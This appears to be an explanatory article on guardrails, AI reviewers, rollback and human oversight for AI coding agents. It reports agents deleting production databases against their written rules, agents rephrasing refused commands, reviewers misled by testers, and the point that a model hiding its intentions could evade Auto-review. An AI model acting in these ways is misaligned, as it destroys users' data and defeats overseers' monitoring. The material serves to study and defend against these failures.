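# Automated Safeguards or Human Judgement as the Last Line of Defence: Guardrails, Rollbacks and Human Intervention

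## What it means to have the last word

Companies, hospitals and governments hand more and more work to automated systems, and some of that work can do damage faster than anyone can react. They therefore add checks, such as software that refuses certain commands, staff who approve or halt others, and backups that let engineers undo mistakes. The *final safeguard*, or last line of defence, is the last check that can still prevent or limit harm after every earlier one has failed. Engineers, regulators and researchers disagree about whether it should be a machine or a person. Pilots and reactor operators have faced this question for decades, and *AI agents*, AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands or sending payments, have made it pressing again.

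### A database gone in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had run into a credential mismatch in staging, a test copy of the system. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the agent then sent the deletion command with a broadly scoped API token, a key that lets a program send commands to an outside service. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, wrote that a single call to Railway, which hosted the data, removed the database and its backups in nine seconds.

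A *guardrail*, an automated control that blocks or restricts an action before it takes effect, could have stopped the command. The agent had been given written safety rules, but by its own later account it broke them, guessing instead of verifying and running a destructive command that nobody had requested. (Such accounts are weak evidence about causes, since agents can misreport their own behaviour.) Written rules are part of the text a model reads, so they make a bad command less likely but cannot block it once the model has issued it. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, had the same problem in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze" that should have kept production systems unchanged.

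An effective guardrail would have been outside the model. If the token had been valid only for staging, Railway would have rejected the call regardless of what the agent had concluded. But engineers do sometimes want to delete a production database, and a rule based only on the command cannot separate wanted deletions from unwanted ones.

*Human approval* requires a person to accept or reject a proposed action before it runs. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for approval. If it had asked, the outcome would have depended on what the prompt showed. An engineer who thought the agent was busy in a test environment could easily answer "Delete the production database and all its backups?" but would struggle to judge a raw command containing a storage identifier, because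 that would require knowing what the agent had failed to check. Mistakes also become more likely with repetition, because people scrutinise requests less as they answer more of them, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation when it is wrong, which is called *automation bias*.

*Human intervention* means a person stopping, overriding or taking over a system that is already running. The simplest form is an emergency stop. Anyone at PocketOS would have had nine seconds to use one, and in practice less, because a single call caused the whole loss. An essay on AIhub argues that autonomous systems act faster than human oversight can intercept, and that this is one cause of an "accountability vacuum" around AI. A stop helps far more when harm accumulates, for example when an agent corrupts customer records one by one over an afternoon. Stopping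 that agent would protect the remaining records but would not restore the ones already corrupted.

*Rollback* returns a system to an earlier good state after an action has taken effect. PocketOS kept its backups on the same storage volume as its live data, so one deletion destroyed both. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the outage at 30 hours. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a weaker source that gets the date of the deletion wrong, adds that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the discussion of Crane's post on X. If so, the final safeguard at PocketOS was the unplanned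 intervention of an executive who happened to read the thread.

DataTalks.Club, which runs a course platform, had a similar accident with less serious consequences. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* recounts that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud provider, restored its deleted database within 24 hours. The owner, Grigorev, then added backups in more places, daily restore tests and deletion protection, but did not change the agent's configuration. Even a perfect restore cannot return a lost day of trading or recall a payment that has already gone out. Rollback offers no protection against an *irreversible action*, which is one whose harm nobody can undo without unacceptable losses.

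### Four jobs under one name

Most proposals for controlling such systems ask for a "human in the loop", a phrase that is too broad. Stryker's IBM explainer, *What is human-in-the-loop?*, applies it wherever a person takes part in the "operation, supervision or decision-making" of an automated system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three different traditions. In aviation the person must prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the person must authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning the person's responses are used for further training. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), an article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, explains in its opening chapter why the usual definition misleads. To establish who has the last word, we need to distinguish at least four jobs that the human might do.

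| The person's job | When the person acts | What the person can still change | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Before the action runs | That one action | Refuse the deletion; Railway's interface asked nobody |
| Watching and stopping | While the system runs | Whatever has not happened yet | Notice and react within nine seconds |
| Setting the rules | Before the system starts | Every later action of that kind | Narrow the token, move the backups |
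| Hearing appeals | After the action | The remedy, and the rule for next time | Decide what customers are owed |

The speed of automated systems undermines the first two jobs but hardly affects the others. An engineer can spend a week deciding what a token may access, but she is deciding about deletions in general, months before any particular one, and will miss the kinds she did not imagine. Someone hearing an appeal can see the whole case, but only after the damage is done. *Escalation*, in which an automated system passes a decision to a person, combines two of the jobs, because people must both write the rule for which cases to escalate and decide those cases. An *override* is a decision that replaces what the system recommended or was about to do. It can come from an approver, a watcher or an appeal body.

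In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify human involvement using oracle machines, a concept from computability theory for programs that can query an outside source and use the answers. They distinguish trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end point, and close interaction between person and program. An approval prompt is the second kind, since it consists of one query and one human answer. They argue that the choice between these setups matters legally because there is an unavoidable trade-off between attributing legal responsibility and explaining the AI in technical terms.

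### The case for engineered safeguards

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued against routine approval. He told Lyons (2026), in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions begin well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to a nurse in a hospital emergency department who runs to every alarm on the first day but stops running after weeks of meaningless alarms, until eventually a patient is harmed. He adds that people, like language models, give different answers to the same question on different days, and that we tolerate this in people mainly because we are used to it.

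He also described agents as goal-seeking in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. An agent told to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it, and if it is told only that it lacks permission, it tries another way to do the same thing. A reviewer who refuses one command will therefore soon face a rephrased version of it. Amazon's answer has three layers: fixed guardrails that prohibit destructive actions, a ceiling on each agent's privileges, and narrower permissions that software generates for the task at hand. Access limits are attractive because they work at the agent's speed and apply the same way to the ten-thousandth request as to the first.

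Brandwine's position is milder than the headlines about it. He would keep human approval for places "where you absolutely need it", and he holds the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does. The Next Web also reports that none of Amazon's layers is foolproof. Three months earlier, after a run of outages, Amazon's retail business had begun to require a senior engineer's sign-off on every AI-assisted code change by junior and mid-level staff, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. This does not quite contradict Brandwine, since code review is slower and rarer than approving an agent's every command, but it does show a company turning to human approval after its other controls failed. By November 2026 the head of AWS, Matt Garman, was asking for stricter controls, access limits and continuous monitoring of agents, according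 to Skai.gr's *AWS* (2026).

The Next Web overstates the evidence when it counts Google, Microsoft and IBM as agreeing with Amazon. Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said in April 2026 that his industry had moved to "an AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans". TechRadar reports that he made the remark at a press conference about security products, and he was speaking of defence against cyberattacks, where the attacker sets the pace. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was writing about a different subject, AI systems that improve with use. The Next Web reports that IBM wants human accountability at every stage of development and regards putting a human in the loop as "liability laundering", a way of moving blame onto a reviewer. Yet in CIOL's *Building Responsible AI at Scale*, an interview from February 2026, IBM's position was that critical decisions stay human-driven,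 "with humans always in the loop". IBM objects to reviewers who exist to take the blame, but it has not proposed that machines should have the last word.

An article in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, argues that the law cannot order a person to intervene at the moment a system fails, because months of reliable service have left that person disengaged and least able to react.

### The case for human judgement

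The opposing view starts from accountability. IBM's *AI decision-making* revisits a 1979 IBM training manual, which argued that a computer cannot be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, says much the same in IBM's *The ethicist’s rule*: "The only accountable entity is the human being". Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It’s an Ethical Position* treats a person's place in the loop as a moral decision that designers should not optimise away.

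Regulators have largely favoured giving humans the last word. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interpret, disregard and reverse the output, and to intervene. In the United States, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds that human review is becoming the default safeguard in White House policy and state legislation. According to a May 2025 legal survey quoted in IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025), regulators and courts insist that ultimate responsibility "must remain anchored to human decision-makers".

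Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so no test before release can cover everything an agent might do, and Mitchell and colleagues conclude that somebody has to judge its actions while it runs. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) argues that the value of human review lies in "the rare, hard case a human caught", not in routine agreement. A guardrail applies a decision that somebody made earlier, so when a case depends on values that no rule has settled, someone must still be free to decide differently.

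Mitchell and colleagues accept nearly everything Brandwine says about tired reviewers, and also argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs. But they blame these problems on how companies build and deploy agents, and propose to fix them with deliberate points of friction, staff rotation and training. The remaining disagreement is over whether companies can keep reviewers attentive at a reasonable cost, which is an empirical question.

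### Who errs less, and who may decide

Much of the disagreement is about accuracy, which people can measure. The *miss rate* of a check is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of safe actions it stops. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A check with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 2% would stop eight of the dangerous actions and about 200 safe ones, so a reviewer would see about 25 false alarms for each real one. This is the problem in Brandwine's emergency department, and it comes from the rarity of danger as much as from the quality of the check.

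To compare a guardrail with a reviewer, let *p* be the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate, *f* the false alarm rate, *H* the harm from one miss and *D* the harm from stopping one safe action. The expected loss per action is *pmH* + (1 − *p*)*fD*, and the check with the lower expected loss is better for that kind of action. For an irreversible action, *H* can be so large that the comparison depends almost entirely on the miss rate.

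No value of *m* settles who is entitled to decide. If a system that rules on disability benefits errs less often than the caseworkers it replaced, a claimant it turns down could accept that statistic and still object that nobody accountable had considered the claim. *Humans in the Loop* gives reasons for including a person that don't concern accuracy, such as the dignity of whoever the decision affects and the need for someone to bear responsibility. It also lists less flattering reasons, including using the human as a "liability sponge" or as mere proof that somebody did something about the risk.

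The two disputes are connected. Measuring errors requires agreement on what counts as an error. Everyone agrees on that in the PocketOS case, but people in a benefits office may disagree about what the right decision was, and whoever picks the standard has already exercised the authority in dispute. Entitlement to decide is also worth little without the capacity to use it, because a reviewer who clicks through prompts without reading them isn't deciding anything.

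Entitlement also leaves open which of the four jobs a person must do. Under Brandwine's rule, the employee who deployed an agent is answerable for an outage even though they approved none of the steps. Anyone who wants a person to approve each action beforehand has to explain why being answerable afterwards is not enough. That is easy when the harm is irreversible and an appeal would come too late, but much harder for the thousands of small commands an agent runs in a day. Defenders of automatic safeguards also have to explain who has the authority to challenge, override or suspend a guardrail, because a person wrote every one. FedScoop, writing about military and civilian agencies, asks the same question about the systems that guardrails govern.

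## Guardrails that block an action before it runs

A guardrail can decide whether to allow a proposed action by checking it against fixed rules or by having a second AI model review it in context. Companies that sell coding agents now combine the two methods. Fixed rules settle most actions immediately, and a model reviews the rest.

### Fixed rules

Permissions determine which files, accounts and services an agent can use. A *sandbox* confines its commands to an isolated part of the computer, often a single project folder without internet access. Spending limits cap the money or computing time an agent can use, and prohibitions block a named action regardless of who requests it. In each case, a program outside the model checks the file path, command, address or amount in the agent's proposed action against a rule, then either runs the action or returns an error. Because no model takes part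 in the check, the agent cannot change the result by arguing for an exception, and identical requests always get identical results.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a gate of this kind with a page of written instructions. Three coding agents worked on small projects that contained temptations, including an expired credential beside a broadly scoped token, which closely resembles the situation at PocketOS. In 90 steps behind the gate, one agent made forbidden requests in five, and the gate blocked them all. In 45 runs without a gate, such requests reached the test service in seven. The gate's perfect record is unsurprising, since Dhuri built it to refuse exactly those requests. The effect of the written instructions is harder to assess, because agents attempted forbidden requests only three times without them and twice with them, and at most boundaries a scripting error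 kept Dhuri from testing the instructions without the gate. OpenAI's Codex followed an instruction that conflicted with its tasks, which lowered its score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%.

Rules this dependable can also block legitimate work. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted malicious content in 23 coding tasks and ran six agent products on them, with built-in protections on and off and the same underlying model throughout. Cutting off network access lowered the success rate of attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also lowered the completion rate for legitimate work by 24.5 percentage points. Read-only mode lowered the completion rate by 34 points. An attack and a legitimate task often need the same capability, so an agent without internet access can neither leak a password nor download a library. Lists of allowed or forbidden commands had little or no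 effect on legitimate work. But such lists leave most capabilities in place, so an agent can sometimes produce a forbidden result in a way that the list doesn't cover.

Many boundaries cannot become fixed rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and looked for built-in controls that could enforce them. An automated classifier matched 16.6% of the rules to a control, but in a sample, human annotators upheld only about a third of its matches. A permission can block a file path, but "never commit secrets" depends on what the file contains, and other rules depend on what an action means or on the state of the system.

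People also loosen rules that get in their way. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own standing permissions for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these permissions were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found the same habit among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

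### One request through Auto-review

In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, which has a model approve or reject requests instead of the developer. For example, a developer might ask Codex to fix a failing test, and the fix might need a library from the internet. Codex reads the project, edits its files and runs the tests inside the sandbox without review. Downloading the library needs network access, which the sandbox blocks, so Codex requests approval.

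According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the request then goes to a separate Codex agent, which receives a condensed transcript containing the developer's messages, the first agent's visible updates, relevant commands with their results, and the exact action proposed. It does not receive the first agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer weighs what the developer wanted, the security policy and the likely impact. If it approves, the download runs. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and the first agent must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the developer. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the first agent's turn.

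Trębacz and colleagues report a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted a person 720 times instead of three, or about 240 times as often. The snapshot does not show how often the reviewer is right, because it does not count the dangerous actions among the 713 approvals or the 9,280 actions that skipped review.

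### One request through auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a similar reviewer as a research preview in March 2026, and Anthropic began making it the default in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code. Some exist only on the user's machine, while others are on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them.

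The agent first lists the branches, which needs no review because it changes nothing. Edits to files in the project folder also skip review, because people can inspect them later through version control, which keeps a history of changes. The agent then writes a command to delete branches on the shared server. Claude Code checks the command against any fixed rules. A "deny" rule blocks it outright, and an "ask" rule refers it to the user. If no rule applies, the command goes to the *classifier*, a second model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to err towards blocking. It examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, only if it flags the command. Here it should block the command, because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent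 receives the reason and can choose a narrower action or ask the user.

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, lists what Claude Code sends to the classifier: the user's messages, the agent's actions other than simple look-ups, and the project's instruction file. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also withholds the results of commands, because an attacker could have planted instructions there. However, the agent's information about who owns a branch often comes from those results, and the classifier cannot check it without them.

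After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. At launch, Claude Code ended unattended runs at this threshold because no user was there to approve actions. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

Both products also define who may overrule the check. A Codex user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse. A Claude Code user can clear many blocks by naming the exact action in a message. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "force-push this branch" counts as permission to overwrite that branch's history, but "clean up the repo" does not. While auto mode is on, users cannot clear blocks in the most serious category, which includes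 sending private data outside the organisation. Administrators can also impose deny rules that no employee can override. Prohibitions they write in plain language for the classifier are weaker, because a developer can override an ordinary one by adding an exception.

### What the tests measured

Published miss rates vary widely, mostly because the test sets differ. In the table, an action is *overeager* if the agent, trying to finish its task, goes beyond what the user would approve. The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test.

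| Reviewer and type of danger | Test cases | Who reported it | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review, overeager actions | Synthetic | OpenAI, the vendor | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, three types of prompt injection | Synthetic | OpenAI, the vendor | 0.7% |
| Auto mode, overeager actions | 52 from real sessions | Anthropic, the vendor | 17% |
| Auto mode, attempts to send data out | 1,000 synthetic | Anthropic, the vendor | 5.7% |
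| Auto mode, attacks by Apollo Research | Synthetic, inserted into real sessions | Anthropic, the vendor | 12%, then 7% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests | 142 unsafe actions | Ji and colleagues, independent | 81.0% |

OpenAI reported that the reviewer's *recall*, the share of dangerous actions it caught, was 90.3% for overeager actions and 99.3% for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Trębacz and colleagues note in a footnote that the 99.3% covers three categories of attack, and that recall falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. They explain that when the reviewer let these extra cases through, it was mostly because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. On a third test, the hard version of MonitoringBench, the reviewer would have rejected at least one action in 96.1% of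 the dangerous sequences. On real internal traffic, it approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, so its false alarm rate there was at most 0.9%, and lower if some of those users had approved something they shouldn't have.

Auto mode's 17% miss rate at launch comes from 52 cases, of which it missed about nine. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between roughly 9% and 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The false alarm rate of 0.4% is more precise because it comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees.

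Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later spent two weeks attacking auto mode. Anthropic reports that it then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects, and that Apollo retested it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including some that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and some it had held back. On the held-back attacks alone, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed all the attacks to find weaknesses.

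Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against its own products and OpenAI's. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. The tests are weak evidence about auto mode, which had almost nothing to stop because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models with no guardrail. They are more informative about Auto-review, which together with its sandbox cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds, from 19.03% when the model had full access. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

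In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work could account for some of the gap.

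Outsiders have trouble checking such figures. *Ajar* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not released auto mode's classifier separately, so researchers must test it inside Claude Code and can score it only on actions the agent agrees to propose. OpenAI, by contrast, has published Auto-review's code and default policy.

### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

In the earlier example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At auto mode's launch rates, the classifier would catch about eight of the dangerous actions (10 × 0.83) and miss about two. It would also block about 40 of the safe ones (9,990 × 0.004). Only about one in six of its roughly 48 blocks would stop a dangerous action.

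Anthropic reports that the quick first judgement alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions and stopped 8.5% of safe ones. In the same example, it would catch about nine dangerous actions and raise about 850 false alarms. Adding the second, slower judgement therefore removes about 810 needless blocks but lets one more dangerous action through. People could not answer 850 alarms carefully, but in auto mode most false alarms go back to the agent, which tries something else. Anthropic could therefore accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

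In the symbols from the comparison of guardrails and reviewers, such a check prevents an expected loss of *p*(1 − *m*)*H* per action and causes an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*fD*. With *p* at 0.001, *m* at 0.17 and *f* at 0.004, the check is worth having whenever a dangerous action does more than about five times as much harm as a needless block. Deleting almost any database meets that condition. The two misses still matter, because at these rates the check would miss about 170 dangerous actions a day at a company whose agents take a million actions daily.

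The same arithmetic weakens Anthropic's claim that denials at Gusto, a payroll company, are evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". About 10% of Gusto's sessions include a denial, but at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 safe actions has about a 10% chance of a denial anyway.

### Why the stress test found 81%

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. They varied how specific the request was, how many targets its wording matched and how much was at stake. Each request covered a definite set of targets. For example, "My stale job for ticket 4812" covered that user's jobs for that ticket, but the system also held similarly named jobs belonging to other tickets and other people. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected a target the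 user had not authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them. It also stopped 22 of the 111 safe actions, a false alarm rate of 19.8%.

Part of the difference from 17% comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored items, and auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without review. Such edits made up 36.8% of all the actions and 51 of the 115 misses. This is partly a product of the test, which kept the live system's records in the project folder, unlike many real projects. But the classifier also missed 64 of the 91 actions it did review, or 70.3%, so most of the difference comes from the cases themselves.

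Anthropic's analysis of its own misses helps to explain this. In most of them, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. When a user said "clean up the PR", for example, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic's 52 cases include some problems of this kind, whereas the stress test consists almost entirely of them. Anthropic uses branch deletion as an example of what auto mode blocks, but in the stress test 17 of 22 unsafe branch actions got through, even though the classifier had reviewed them all.

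Missing information probably contributed too, because the classifier does not receive the command results that would show who owns what. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reviewers that did have such evidence. Each reviewer received the relevant policy and grants, and judged the same operation with and without valid permission. Two matched the experts' labels on all 160 test cases. The other six made mistakes, and some made many, so written evidence makes a good decision possible but doesn't guarantee it. A loosely worded request to tidy up a shared system may not contain enough evidence for any reviewer, human or machine, to decide well.

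The 81% also has weaknesses. Another Claude model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe, and a human annotator who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The test also dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier following Apollo's attacks. Ji and colleagues treat the two rates as measurements of different workloads. Engineers should therefore estimate the miss rate from the requests their agent will actually receive, and a team that gives vague instructions about shared systems should not assume a miss rate of 17%.

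### What a reviewer cannot cover

Both products review only part of what an agent does. Auto-review examines requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so an agent that damages files it already has permission to change never triggers it. Auto mode has the same gap for ordinary edits in the project folder. Fixed rules can widen this gap, and Anthropic warns that even a narrow standing permission can let a destructive variant of a command run before the classifier checks it. A setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier closes this gap but adds delay.

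A reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots, which would be a common-cause failure, as at PocketOS. Auto-review uses one Codex agent to check another. Auto mode's classifier ran at launch on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Ji and colleagues used as their agent. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default but, according to Anthropic's documentation, can fall back on the session's own model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. If one copy of a model takes "stale" to include a colleague's job, another copy could easily do the same. Withholding the agent's explanations reduces the overlap, but the agent and classifier still read the same project instruction file, so a mistake in that file can mislead both. None of the tests in the table compared reviewers related to the agent with unrelated ones, and the size of the effect remains unknown.

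Adding a reviewer from a different model family can block lawful requests. Jing and colleagues placed GPT-OSS Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B, which had wrongly approved one request out of 1,215. The second reviewer blocked that request but also refused 171 lawful ones. They also found that a high number of blocks can hide a broken reviewer. When they asked a smaller model for a structured explanation, it returned an unusable answer in at least 117 of 160 cases, and each unusable answer stopped the action just as a deliberate refusal would.

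The developers acknowledge that their reviewers have limits. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused, and they do not expect such systems ever to provide firm guarantees. They add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The company directs administrators to fixed deny rules for actions that must never run, and it still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

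## Rollback and the limits of undoing harm

In the example of 10,000 agent actions, auto mode's classifier would miss about two of the ten dangerous ones. How much harm those two do depends largely on whether anyone can undo them. Rollback has an advantage over guardrails because someone only has to recognise the damage afterwards, rather than the bad action in advance.

### How undoing works

The simplest method is to keep copies. A *snapshot* records the whole state of a system at one moment, and restoring it erases every change made since, good or bad. According to Railway's *Backups*, customers of Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, can take snapshots by hand or schedule them daily, weekly or monthly, and the company keeps scheduled copies for a limited time. With a daily schedule, a restore can lose a day's work. *Version history* records each change separately, so an engineer can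 often reverse one edit and keep the later ones. Some systems also hide deleted data immediately but erase it only after a waiting period, during which the user can cancel the deletion.

Backups help less when a faulty update reaches a million machines, because somebody has to restore every machine. Companies therefore release an update to a small share of users first, which engineers call a *canary* release. Suppose a company sends an update to 1% of its machines and compares their crash rate with that of the rest. If the rate rises above a set limit, software automatically reinstalls the old version, and the other 99% never receive the update. This works only if the fault affects the chosen measure. A limit on crashes wouldn't catch an update that miscalculates invoices without crashing any machines.

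As *POLAR* (2026) describes it, STRATUS applies the same idea to agents that repair faults. The agents work in short batches of actions. The system saves a checkpoint for each batch and scores the severity of the problem, and an "Undo Agent" reverses the batch if the score rules out keeping it.

Some actions cannot be undone by restoring an earlier state. A shop cannot erase a card payment that has gone through, but it can send a refund, which is a *compensating action*. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem turned this idea into a general method called the *saga*, which splits a long task into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed ones in reverse order. For example, if a travel program has charged a card and booked a flight but then finds no hotel, it cancels the flight and refunds the charge. The customer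 ends up roughly where she started, though she may have to pay a cancellation fee.

An action is easier still to undo if it has not yet taken effect outside the system. *Cordon* (2026) proposes holding back an agent's external actions until the whole task is finished and validation is complete, then releasing or discarding them together. This does not work for an agent that needs a reply from outside halfway through its task.

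### Undo for AI agents

An agent's own state complicates recovery. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, meaning what it has read and concluded, from the changes it has made in the world. Software can always restore the context to an earlier point, but it can only partly reverse the changes. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms for reversing outside effects, such as payments, were rarer still. *ChronoMem* (2026) gives an agent's long-term memory a version history that users can roll back with a plain-language request, but it does not reverse changes in outside services.

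Restoring an agent without restoring its environment can cause new harm. An agent restored to a point before it paid an invoice has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prototype, ACRFence, that logs irreversible effects so that a restored agent does not blindly repeat them. ACRFence works only for effects that someone has already identified as irreversible. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else.

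Sometimes nobody knows whether there is anything to undo. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error alone does not prove that nothing happened. A payment request that ends in an error message may still have gone through, so an agent may pay twice if it retries, or refund money nobody took if it sends a compensating payment. It is safer to treat the outcome as unknown until the other service's records show whether the payment went through.

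SagaLLM, an adaptation of sagas to agents, uses a language model to choose the compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that the model can invent the wrong compensation or supply the wrong details for the right one. *POLAR* uses a structured description of the available tools to work out the reversing steps before the action runs, so an engineer can inspect the recovery plan while there is still time to refuse the action.

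*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested whether standard undo methods do what people expect. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed the same file, and the experimenters then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a snapshot erased the second writer's work every time. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's changes, preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge made no change and left the conflict for someone to resolve.

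Other results depended on details that few users would think to check. Git, the standard version-control tool, has a documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes). This worked in ordinary cases, but if the agent had committed during a merge, the undo lost Git's record that the merge was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. These small tests on invented data show that an undo command is poor evidence that an action is reversible, but they don't measure how often recovery fails in practice.

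### Acting first and asking later

Waghmare and Sufi sort agent actions into five classes, from those with no effect to those that are irreversible. For actions whose effects the agent can fully restore, their suggested policy is "Act, then notify". The reasoning is that prior approval takes time for every action, while reversal takes effort only when an action turns out badly. A person who reviews an action afterwards also judges what happened instead of predicting it. If undoing an action is easy and reliable, asking first wastes reviewers' limited attention.

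A simple formula shows how far this goes. Let *q* be the share of bad actions that are irreversible and *H* the harm one of them does. For the rest, let *h* be the harm per hour, *T* the hours until somebody detects it, and *c* the cost of reversal. The expected loss per bad action is

(1 − *q*)(*hT* + *c*) + *qH*

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* = 1%, *h* = $100, *T* = 2, *c* = $300 and *H* = $1,000,000. The reversible actions contribute 0.99 × ($200 + $300) = $495, and the irreversible ones contribute 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Nearly all of the total, about $10,500, comes from the 1% of bad actions that are irreversible.

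| Change to the invented figures | Expected loss per bad action |
|---|---|
| None | $10,495 |
| Detection is instant | $10,297 |
| Reversal is free | $10,198 |
| The irreversible share falls to 0.5% | $5,498 |
| One reversal in 100 fails and costs *H* | $20,390 |
| Detection takes 30 days | $81,577 |

Faster detection and cheaper reversal barely help here, because they affect only the $495. Halving the irreversible share saves about $5,000.

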